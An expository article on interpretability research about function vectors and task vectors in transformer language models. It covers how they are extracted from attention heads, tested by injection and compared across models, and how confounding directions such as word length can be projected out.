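# Function vectors in language models and the removal of confounding directions

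## Background: directions inside a language model and what a function vector is

A function vector is a list of numbers, taken from a language model's internal state, that represents a task or a relation between words, such as going from a country to its capital or from a verb to its past tense. The idea comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. If a model represents "give the capital" as a single vector, researchers can extract that vector, compare it with others, and add it to the model's computation to see what changes. In practice, the extracted vectors often also carry information unrelated to the relation, such as word length, and several groups have proposed ways to remove it.

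### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Austria is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Vienna". Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can infer little about how a model predicts the next token from the fact that training rewards it for doing so.

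The computation starts with a lookup: each token has a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in the terms that most later work on function vectors uses. Layers do not overwrite the vector at a position; each layer adds its output to it. The running total is the residual stream, and it is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have put out. For one position, the update at layer ℓ is

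h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after the layer, m(ℓ) is the output of a feed-forward block (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and a(ℓ,1) to a(ℓ,J) are the outputs of the layer's J attention heads.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. The feed-forward block cannot do this, since it works on each position separately. In the Austria example, the prediction comes from the residual stream at the last token, "is", so attention heads must bring information about "Austria" and "capital" to that position. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector there into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

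GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model often used in this literature, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads. The largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads. The residual stream is a vector of several hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every head's output is a vector in that same space, so it makes sense to add up the outputs of heads from different layers. It also makes sense to add an outside vector to the stream while the model runs, which researchers call injection.

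An activation vector is any vector that the model produces on a particular input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "activation" and "representation" interchangeably, as is common. "The representation of Austria" means the residual stream at the token "Austria" after a stated layer, and the vector after layer 2 differs from the one after layer 20.

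### Directions, cosines and projection

One can picture an activation vector as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. This is one reason researchers look for meaning in directions instead of single coordinates. A direction is what remains of a vector when one ignores its length, and it is usually written as a unit vector, which has length 1.

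The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results: x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ. The length of x is |x| = √(x·x). Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity,

cos(x, y) = (x·y) / (|x| |y|)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for opposite ones. Intuitions from two or three dimensions mislead here. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two vectors picked at random are almost always close to orthogonal, so a cosine near zero is what one should expect from unrelated vectors and is weak evidence for anything else.

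The component of x along a unit vector u is (x·u)u, the projection of x onto u. Projecting out u means subtracting that component:

x′ = x − (x·u)u

For example, if x = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the component of x along u is (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to u because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The same holds for any x, so after the operation the data no longer vary along u. If useful information lies partly along u, the operation removes that part too.

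### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the things a model represents line up with directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a simple way to formalise it, in which each concept has its own vector and the hidden state is the sum of the vectors of the concepts it encodes, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. For example, the representation of "Austria" might contain one vector for being a country and another for whatever is specifically Austrian. Replacing the "country" vector with a "capital" vector should then give a representation close to that of "Vienna", and the same swap should take "Switzerland" to "Bern".

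The observation behind the linear representation hypothesis is older than transformers. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word embeddings of an earlier kind of language model, "king" minus "queen" roughly equaled "man" minus "woman". The hypothesis's name caught on much later. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

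*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". The strong version holds that every feature a network uses is a direction, but some transformers represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around a circle. The weak version holds only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, because its defenders can always reply that a failed case was not one of the "some". They propose that any such claim should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. A model that learned to play the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers on its activations were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% at telling whether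 the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

Country to capital is one of the better-supported relations, with separate studies reporting a linear representation of it in Llama 2, GPT-J and OLMo. In GPT-J and OLMo, the relation between a company and its chief executive shows no such structure. The researchers who compared the two relations link the difference to how often the paired words occur together in the training data. Country to capital, the running example here, is therefore a favourable case, and results for it may not carry over to rarer relations. The mathematical arguments for linear structure that Lee and colleagues review cover only the final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. There is no settled explanation for this mismatch.

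Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the hypothesis. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and, at the same time, learns to rewrite a model's activation vectors as sums of a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts on which each direction is active and try to name it.

### Two things called a function vector

Suppose the prompt reads "Austria → Vienna, Switzerland → Bern, Netherlands →". A capable model continues with "Amsterdam", without any instruction to name capitals. Picking up a task from example pairs in the prompt is called in-context learning. The model's weights do not change, so its activations must contain information about the task by the time it produces its answer.

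Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, went looking for it. By intervening on one attention head at a time they found a small set of heads, ten in the case of GPT-J, with a strong effect on whether the model gets such tasks right. They averaged the output of each of these heads at the last token over many prompts for one task, and added up the averages:

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₖ

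This sum is Todd and colleagues' function vector for the task, which we will call a head-based function vector. To test it, they give the model a prompt that contains a query and no examples, and add the vector to the residual stream at the last token, replacing h with h + v. The vector works if the model now answers "Netherlands" with "Amsterdam". In their account, the vector triggers a procedure that the rest of the model executes, rather than carrying out the task by itself.

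*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for something much simpler, the difference b − a between the representations of two words a and b. If a is Austria and b is Vienna, the difference vector is the step from the country to its capital. Switzerland and Bern give a second difference vector. If the relation has its own direction, the two vectors should be nearly parallel, and the direction they share is the relation's function vector in this geometric sense.

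Each task has one head-based function vector, which comes from prompts that demonstrate the task. A difference vector instead comes from a pair of words with no demonstration, and there is one for each pair. The two are easy to confuse because Li and colleagues cite the earlier paper and take their word pairs from its dataset.

Todd and colleagues argue that their vectors are not just differences between word vectors. Their neatest argument uses antonyms. If adding a fixed vector v turned every word into its opposite, then big + v = small and small + v = big, which together give 2v = 0. So v would be zero, and "big" and "small" would be the same point. But they found a vector, built from attention heads, that makes GPT-J produce antonyms in both directions. The argument is sound, but it doesn't cover one-way relations such as country to capital.

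For one-way relations, the evidence that function vectors differ from plain word offsets comes from experiments. Injecting a head-based vector works in the early and middle layers but has almost no effect in the late ones. A plain word offset should persist in the residual stream and work in late layers too, so the computation after injection seems to contribute to the result. Todd and colleagues also built substitute vectors that promote the same output words by the same amounts as the originals. On the country-to-capital task, GPT-J answered 29.0% of queries correctly with the substitute and 83.2% with the real vector. The gap varies by task, though. On English to French, the figures were 42.0% and 44.7%, so promoting the output words accounts for nearly all of the real vector's effect. The layer pattern is therefore the better reason to distinguish function vectors from word offsets.

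*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes function vectors, which come from selected heads, from "task vectors", which researchers take directly from the residual stream while the model processes a set of examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the two seem to capture similar kinds of task information. No comparable result links either of them to difference vectors. A finding about difference vectors, such as that a clean-up step improves them, therefore may not hold for head-based vectors, and vice versa.

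### Geometric quality, causal quality and confounds

A function vector can be good in two senses. Geometric quality is how tightly the difference vectors of one relation cluster and how nearly parallel they are. One can measure it from stored activations without running the model again. Causal quality is how often injecting the vector makes the model perform the intended task. The usual measure is zero-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers on prompts that contain a query and no examples.

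Lee and colleagues make much the same distinction for linear representations in general, between whether a feature is readable from the activations and whether the model uses that representation to produce its output. The best-known demonstration of use comes from Anthropic, where researchers found an SAE direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz note that even such a specific correlation could be a by-product of training. In their view, the evidence that counts is the intervention, in which the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and the model, when asked about its physical form, described itself as the bridge.

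Clear geometric structure and causal effect don't always occur together. A model might arrange countries and capitals in parallel pairs at some layer even though no later layer uses the arrangement. A vector might also trigger a task reliably without showing a clear geometric pattern. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that the heads that drive a task mostly differ from those that encode the underlying concept most consistently. Li and colleagues judge their difference vectors by whether they form clusters and parallelograms, and do not inject them into the model.

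A confounding direction is a direction along which activations vary with something irrelevant to the relation. Li and colleagues call what it encodes a distractor feature. Their main example is word length, though they could not name every distractor they found. As a toy example, suppose one coordinate represents "capital instead of country" and a second represents length in letters. Vienna minus Austria is then (1, −1), and Bern minus Switzerland is (1, −7) because "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". The difference in the length coordinate lowers their cosine similarity to 0.8. Projecting out that coordinate turns both vectors into (1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 1. This calculation doesn't involve running a model, so it doesn't show whether injecting the vectors, before or after projection, would produce the name of a capital.

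## Extracting a function vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues first tried a simpler vector than the one they settled on. They ran GPT-J on prompts that demonstrate antonyms, averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12, and added that average to the residual stream of a prompt that contained only a new word. GPT-J then produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. The residual stream therefore holds some information about the task, but it also holds everything else the model has computed at that position. Only attention heads can bring information about the examples to the last token, so Todd and colleagues looked for the task information in the heads' outputs. Their paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, and much of the later work on function vectors follows its procedure.

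### Choosing the heads

The procedure uses two sets of prompts for each task t. Each prompt in the first set, P(t), shows several input-output pairs and then a query x with correct answer y. Todd and colleagues keep a prompt only if the model ranks the correct answer first, because they want activations from runs in which the model has inferred the task. For the second set, P̃(t), they shuffle the outputs among the inputs, which keeps the same kinds of words but makes the pairs no longer follow the rule. An example is "Austria → Bern, Switzerland → Amsterdam, Netherlands → Vienna, Italy →".

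The first step is to average each head's output at the last token over the intact prompts. For head j in layer ℓ,

ā(ℓ,j,t) = (1/|P(t)|) Σ a(ℓ,j)(p), summed over the prompts p in P(t)

The model then runs on a shuffled prompt p̃, and during this run the experimenters replace the output of one head with that head's average from the intact prompts. If the head carries information about the task, the correct answer should become more likely. The causal indirect effect (CIE) of the head is the size of this gain:

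CIE(ℓ,j | p̃) = Pr(y | p̃, with a(ℓ,j) set to ā(ℓ,j,t)) − Pr(y | p̃)

If the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.15. Averaging over shuffled prompts and then over the set T of all tasks gives the average indirect effect (AIE):

AIE(ℓ,j) = (1/|T|) Σ over t of [ (1/|P̃(t)|) Σ over p̃ of CIE(ℓ,j | p̃) ]

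Todd and colleagues rank all heads by this number and call the set of top heads A. The function vector v(t) is the sum of the averages ā(ℓ,j,t) over the heads in A.

The ranking averages over tasks, so every task uses the same heads, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. In GPT-J, the ten chosen heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the example outputs. Opiełka and colleagues used the same score and found that it is close to zero for most heads and clearly positive for only a few.

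The number of heads is a matter of convention. Todd and colleagues scaled it roughly with model size: 10 for GPT-J, 20 for Llama 2 7B, 50 for Llama 2 13B and 100 for Llama 2 70B. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) used 100 heads for each of five Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

Ranking the heads takes a lot of compute because each head needs its own run on every shuffled prompt. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) uses 100 ten-example prompts for the averages and 25 shuffled ones for the ranking. GPT-J has 448 heads, so ranking them this way takes 11,200 patched runs for one task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averaged the score over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each, which would take almost 1.7 million runs on a model with 448 heads.

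### What injection achieved

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six main tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, country to capital, English to French, past tense and plurals. They injected each vector about a third of the way through the model, which is layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in the largest Llama 2. They used only test queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples, so the accuracies below are shares of those queries. They report similar results without this filter.

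| Model and vector | Shuffled-label prompts | Zero-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no vector | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, layer average | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, head-based function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), no vector | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, head-based function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion), no vector | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion), head-based function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

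The zero-shot column reports the harder test. A shuffled prompt still shows the model the format and the kind of word that should come next, which is probably why GPT-J reaches 39.1% on shuffled prompts without an added vector. A zero-shot prompt shows neither, and adding the layer average raises accuracy by only four percentage points, while adding the sum of ten heads raises it by 52. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for the large Llama 2.

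The vectors also work in prompts that look different from the ones they came from, though their effect varies more. Across 20 other templates, which changed the prefixes and separators around the word pairs, the vectors raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, with a standard deviation of almost 17 points. In ordinary sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the antonym vector led GPT-J to write the antonym within five tokens in 46% to 68% of cases, depending on the sentence, compared with under 3% without the vector. With the English-French vector, GPT-J sometimes went beyond translating the one word and continued the whole sentence in French. The loss of effect in late layers, mentioned earlier, appeared in every model.

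Some of the vectors can also be added and subtracted to make new ones. Take a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and the task of giving the capital of the last country. Todd and colleagues built a vector for this task from three others:

v(last capital) = v(copy last) + v(first capital) − v(copy first)

With this vector, GPT-J answered 60% of queries correctly, compared with 15% using the vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the task and 32% using ten examples in the prompt. These figures cover all queries, including those the model gets wrong with examples. The composed vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight list tasks, in one case by a single point, and beat ten examples on three. It did worst on translating the last word into French, scoring 6%, compared with 16% for the extracted vector and 45% for ten examples. Composition therefore works for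 some pairs of operations, but no one has yet explained which ones.

### What the shuffled labels control for

The shuffled prompts affect which heads enter the sum, but not what those heads contribute to it. We can write a head's average output for a task as c + s, where c is what the head also outputs on shuffled prompts for that task, and s is what it adds when the examples follow the rule. During the ranking, the head's output on the shuffled prompt is already close to c, so replacing it with the average changes it by about s. A strength of this method is that a head that carries only the prompt format has an s near zero and gets a low score, however large its output is.

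However, a head with a large s gets into A, and its whole average, c + s, goes into the function vector. c can include any property that the prompts share, such as the arrow between the words, or the fact that every answer is a single word or that every answer is a city. It may also reflect that a task's answers are consistently longer than its inputs. Composition doesn't remove this part either. The formula above adds two vectors and subtracts one, so if all three share a common part, one copy of it remains.

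Some evidence suggests that heads do produce large outputs unrelated to the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tests a less compute-intensive way to select heads, based on how far each head's output departs from a baseline. Ranking heads by raw magnitude, without subtracting the baseline, kept only five or six of the same top ten, and the resulting vector for capitals got no answers right at any injection strength. Todd and colleagues' ranking avoids this problem by other means when choosing heads, but their procedure doesn't subtract a baseline from the sum of the heads' outputs. Mean-centring, which subtracts an average activation, is one attempt to address this.

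It's less clear how much harm the common part does. Some of it may help, since a bare query doesn't indicate that a one-word answer should follow. Opiełka and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the ranking is less sensitive to question format than the vector is. When they patched head outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts, the procedure selected the same heads, even though the function vectors from different question formats are nearly orthogonal.

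Another way to see what a function vector contains is the logit lens, which multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to show which words it promotes. For country to capital, Todd and colleagues got Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. For English to French they got fragments and symbols, although that vector also works when injected. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks and six models and found that injection often succeeds where the logit lens can't recover the correct answer at any intermediate layer, although Nadaf had expected the two to fail together. Content that the logit lens can't decode may therefore still matter, which makes confounds hard to find by inspection.

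### Task vectors, a simpler alternative

Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson published a related method in the same year, 2023, without any selection of heads. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, describe both methods with one formula for the injection:

h ← αh + λv

For a head-based function vector, α = 1 and λ = 1, so the vector is added to the existing residual stream. Hendel and colleagues' task vector is the residual stream itself, taken after some layer ℓ at the last token of a prompt with a few examples, so they only have to choose ℓ. They inject it with α = 0, which overwrites the residual stream at the same position in a new prompt.

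The method needs no shuffled prompts or ranking, but it doesn't try to separate the task from whatever else the model has computed at that position, which may include traces of the particular examples. Overwriting also deletes what the model had gathered there about the new query, so later layers have to fetch it again from the query's own position. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors also form in small transformers trained from scratch to do linear regression on synthetic data, but they were noisy, and the researchers had to change the training to make them clearer.

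### Reliability across 36 models

Todd and colleagues tested five models. In work presented at the ACL conference in 2025, Da Silva and colleagues ran both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tense, country to capital, and translation in both directions between English and four languages. For each model and task, they compared accuracy after injection with the model's accuracy on prompts with five examples.

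For function vectors, they searched over every layer, eight head counts from 2 to 1,024, and eight injection strengths λ from 0.5 to 64. They also reported results for default settings, with λ = 1 and few heads. The table gives the share of model-task combinations in which injection recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | 50% recovered | 75% recovered | 90% recovered | Fully recovered |
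|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that neither method generalises. The default row probably understates how well Todd and colleagues' method works, because it allows only 2 or 16 heads for models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas Todd and colleagues used 50 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The second row overstates it, because it takes the best of 64 settings of heads and strength at every layer, on tests of 50 word pairs, so some of the high scores will be luck. Da Silva and colleagues tried far fewer settings for the task vector, so its lower scores are hard to compare with the function vector's. Even so, in about a quarter of the combinations, no setting of the function vector recovered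 half of what five examples achieve.

The study is also evidence against the idea that a handful of heads is enough. On country to capital, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral v0.3 responded to the function vector only when the vector included at least 128 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512 heads, half of the model's total. Across models, translation from English needed more heads than translation into English or the linguistic and factual tasks. Instruction-tuned and other post-trained models responded better to function vectors than their base versions did, but worse to task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures, including the numbers of layers and heads and the vocabulary sizes, and found no pattern that explains which models respond.

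A low score after injecting a function vector may come from a confound in the vector, but it may equally come from using too few heads, choosing the wrong layer, or a vector that is too short relative to the residual stream. A comparison of vectors before and after removing confounding directions therefore needs to search these settings for both.

### How single examples add up

An average over a hundred prompts doesn't show what each prompt and each example contributes, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, define a separate function vector for each prompt. They still choose heads by their causal effect, but sum the chosen heads' outputs on that prompt alone. Most of their reported results come from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

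To isolate the contribution of example i, they block attention so that the last token can see only that example and the query. The heads' outputs then give a vector vᵢ. Next they fit the full vector as a weighted sum,

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

using one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. The fit is good, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 between the sum and the real vector. The sum also works when injected, recovering most of the accuracy of the original on zero-shot prompts. This second test is important because two vectors can be almost parallel and still differ in the small component that the model uses.

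On ordinary prompts, the heads pay more attention to later examples than to earlier ones. When some examples are ambiguous, the heads pay more attention to the unambiguous ones. In a past-tense task, "cut → cut" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "go → went" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues made prompts with two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one. On ten-example past-tense prompts, the unambiguous examples got 32% of the heads' attention to examples when the model processed each example in isolation, and 61% when examples could also draw on earlier ones, as they normally do.

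This exchange between examples could improve the function vector in two ways. It could change where the heads attend, which depends on the query and key vectors, or what they copy from there, which depends on the value vectors. Wang and colleagues tested all four combinations by taking each part from either the normal model or the one with isolated examples. Changing where the heads attend gave larger and more consistent improvements than changing what they copy, which helped in some cases and did harm in others.

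If examples add up in this way, the effect of a confound should depend on how many examples share it. Averaging over prompts shrinks a peculiarity of one example, which already has a small weight within its prompt, but does not remove a feature that all the examples share, such as the separator. The ambiguity experiments suggest that the model can reduce the influence of examples that are less informative about the task, but they do not test for features such as word length.

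### Faster selection and trained vectors

In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) use layer-wise relevance propagation to reduce the computation needed to rank heads. This method starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards through the network, assigning each component a share. One backward pass scores all the heads, so they don't have to be patched one at a time. Working with instructions, they report that this selection is both much more efficient and more accurate. They also find that adding each vector at its own head's output gives higher accuracy than summing the vectors and injecting the total. *Attention Mean Fields* also tried adding the vectors separately, which changed the scores but not the ranking of the selection methods.

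Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, keep the original head-based vector but treat it as a starting point. They inject it, compare the model's prediction with the correct word, and adjust the vector by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The quantity they minimise is

L = CE(predicted word, correct word) + λ|v|

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct word a high probability, and the second term keeps the vector from growing too long. (This λ is a penalty weight, unrelated to the injection strength above.) Some relations had as few as ten word pairs for training.

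With injection at layer 15 of GPT-J, the trained vector gave an average zero-shot accuracy of 75.2% on the six main tasks, compared with 42.3% for the original vector and 45.7% for mean-centring. Mean-centring's developers reported that layer 15 works best for their method, while Todd and colleagues injected the original vector at layer 9, so the choice of layer may explain part of the original vector's lower accuracy. Training from random numbers instead of the head-based vector tended to give weaker results.

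Training the vector also brought the model's activations closer to human judgments of similarity between relations. Kang and colleagues compared activations in the layer after injection with ratings from two psychology experiments, in which people rated, for example, how similar the relation in black:white is to that in happy:sad. In the first experiment, the correlation barely changed, from 0.779 with the original vector to 0.788 with the trained one. In the second, it rose from 0.668 to 0.831.

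Kang and colleagues also combined trained vectors for 118 relations to solve analogies outside that set. Given "nose : scent", they estimated how well each of the 118 relations fit the pair, used the estimates to weight the vectors, and injected the weighted sum while the model completed "antenna :". They tested this on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. The correct word was among the model's top five predictions on more of the questions, with gains of 18.6 percentage points for GPT-J and 6.1 for Llama 3.1.

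Extraction shows what the chosen heads output when a model performs a task, while training finds a vector that makes the model perform it, which may differ from anything the model produces by itself. Because the loss rewards only correct answers, training can keep a confounding direction that doesn't lower the score, or add one that raises it. If a trained vector makes the model perform the task well, that is therefore only weak evidence that training has reduced the confounding.

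### Limits of a single vector

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ask what a single vector can do at best, focusing on Hendel and colleagues' task vector. They conjecture that it acts as one artificial example, a weighted blend of the real examples in the prompt.

The argument starts with a simplified transformer that has linear attention and learns linear regression. Each task is a matrix W, and each example is a pair (x, y) with y = Wx. Earlier mathematical work had shown that one attention layer in such a model can carry out a step of gradient descent on an estimate of W. Dong and colleagues added an empty token between x and y to play the role of the arrow in a prompt. They showed that training can lead the model to store a blend of the examples there. With the inputs as columns of a matrix X, the outputs as columns of Y, and β as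 the list of weights, the blend is the pair (Xβ, Yβ). If a new prompt contains only this pair and a query, the model's estimate of the task is

W′ = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so the prediction always lies along the direction Yβ, and the query affects only its length and sign.

A rank-one matrix W generally cannot swap two vectors. Suppose y = Wx and x = Wy for non-zero vectors x and y. Both are outputs of W, which all lie on one line, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. W can therefore swap a vector only with itself or its negative.

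To test this on a real model, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses. One combined task is to switch the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". With ten examples in the prompt, Llama 7B gets this right every time. With a task vector, it scores 91% on lower to upper case and 99% on upper to lower, but only 55% on the combined task, where it usually gives the right letter but often in the wrong case. Similarly, when converting singulars to plurals and back, it scores 76% with examples and 51% with the vector. The exceptions fit the theory. With the vector, the model scores 98% on copying, where y = x. On antonyms, which may be close to y = −x, it scores 73%, compared with 83% with examples.

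Some of the combined tasks are less clean tests. For present and past tense, accuracy is only 52% even with ten examples, so the vector's 33% reflects the difficulty of the task for the model. The claim that a task vector amounts to one example describes the vector's form, and its effect can be stronger than that of one example. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama, injecting a task vector with no examples beat one real example on four of five groups of tasks, by 6 to 29 percentage points. This does not contradict the conjecture, because a blend of ten examples can be more informative than any one of them.

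The blend resembles what Wang and colleagues found for head-based vectors, which also come close to weighted sums over examples. The weights in Dong and colleagues' model depend only on an example's position, whereas attention in Gemma also depends on how clearly the example identifies the task. The rank-one limit comes from the simplified model and from tests with task vectors, so it may not apply in the same way to a sum of head outputs, which is added to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

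Several vectors might work better than one. Dong and colleagues put a separate task vector at every arrow in a prompt that also contains real examples. With four examples, the 13-billion-parameter Llama's average accuracy was 81.5% without a task vector, 84.7% with one, and 85.6% with one at every arrow. On the combined tasks, accuracy was 67.2%, 70.4% and 72.5% respectively, so most of the errors remained.

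## Relations as differences between word representations

A difference vector can be computed from just the representations of two words, without example prompts or a ranking of attention heads. It can represent a whole relation only if different pairs of words with that relation give similar vectors. This requirement has a strict version and a looser one.

### Parallelograms and trapezoids

Suppose that going from a country to its capital always means adding the same vector r. Then Vienna = Austria + r and Bern = Switzerland + r. For any two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) of the relation,

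b − a ≈ d − c

and the four words form the corners of a parallelogram. Rearranging gives c − a ≈ d − b, so a parallelogram always involves a second relation. With man, woman, king and queen, one pair of sides turns male into female and the other turns a commoner into royalty, as Li and colleagues point out. With the countries, the step from Austria to Switzerland has to equal the step from Vienna to Bern.

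The looser version requires only a shared direction:

b − a ≈ k(d − c), for some positive number k

The differences may now have different lengths, and the four words form a trapezoid, with one pair of parallel sides. Adding Vienna − Austria to Switzerland then moves the vector in the right direction, but the result may fall short of Bern or overshoot it.

Let p = b − a and q = d − c. The Euclidean distance |p − q| is zero only if p and q have the same direction and length, so it tests for a parallelogram. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it tests for a trapezoid. The two measures can rank matches differently. If p = (2, 0), then (6, 0) is at distance 4 from p with a cosine of 1, while (2, 1) is at distance 1 with a cosine of 0.89. If p and q are first scaled to length 1, then |p − q|² = 2 − 2cos(p, q), and the two measures always give the same ranking. A method that groups vectors by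 Euclidean distance therefore tests for parallelograms when applied to the raw differences and for trapezoids when applied to the normalised ones.

### From word2vec to language models

Word2vec, the 2013 method behind the king and queen example, learns one fixed vector for each word from the words that tend to occur near it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts that the same arithmetic worked for word forms, so that adding the difference between the vectors for "walker" and "walk" to the vector for "swim" led to "swimmer". In later tests, as summarized by Xia and Kalita (2025) in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, vector differences captured inflections, such as verb tenses, better than derived words such as "walker", and encyclopedic facts better than dictionary relations.

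In a transformer, a word's vector changes from layer to layer and depends on the preceding text. It also contains a lot of information besides meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat", which is also a lower-case English word that starts with "b" and looks like "coat". The paper argues that word2vec-style arithmetic works only in the part of the space that carries meaning. When Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms and trapezoids in Gemma 2 2B, most candidates were far from either shape. They note that several earlier papers had found that even man, woman, king and queen form a poor parallelogram.

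### An added relation vector in GPT-2

A model can use addition even if the four words in an analogy don't form a neat parallelogram. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found evidence that GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers, adds something like a relation vector. They gave it prompts with one solved example and applied the logit lens after every layer. When the question was about the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The feed-forward block in layer 19 caused this change by adding its output, o, to the residual stream.

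If o represents "capital of" and not Warsaw in particular, it should also work for other countries. Merullo and colleagues tested this on nonsense prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which lead the model to predict "China" and contain nothing to suggest capital cities. They replaced the feed-forward outputs in the last six layers with o. They did the same with vectors for capitalising a word and for the past tense, each taken from a single prompt.

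The correct answer became the model's top prediction in 21.3% of cases for capital cities, 53.5% for capitalising and 7.8% for the past tense. Its average rank improved much more consistently, from about 10th to 3rd for capital cities and from about 7th to 3rd for regular verbs. The vectors therefore seem to point in roughly the right direction, but often don't make the correct answer the top prediction. In about 37% of the country cases, the intervention had no real effect, and the country usually remained the top prediction. The researchers suspect that the model had only weak associations between some countries and their capitals.

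An offset should also work in reverse, and subtracting the capitalising vector does turn capitals into lower case. In a task where the answer was a capitalised colour word, Merullo and colleagues removed the feed-forward blocks in the top third of the model, which reduced accuracy from 41% to 4.5%. Adding the vector in their place raised it to 29.5%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0%. Comparing these results with the 4.5% baseline separates the effect of the vector from the effect of removing the blocks.

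These results may not generalise far. Finding the right layers took manual analysis of one model, and in GPT-J the same procedure worked well for capitalising but only weakly for capital cities and the past tense. The capitalising vector was also less effective when the tokenizer split the capitalised word, as it splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple". The mechanism also seems to be for recalling what the model learned in training. When the prompt already contains the answer, the model doesn't go through the stage in which the country is the top prediction, and removing many of its feed-forward blocks does much less damage.

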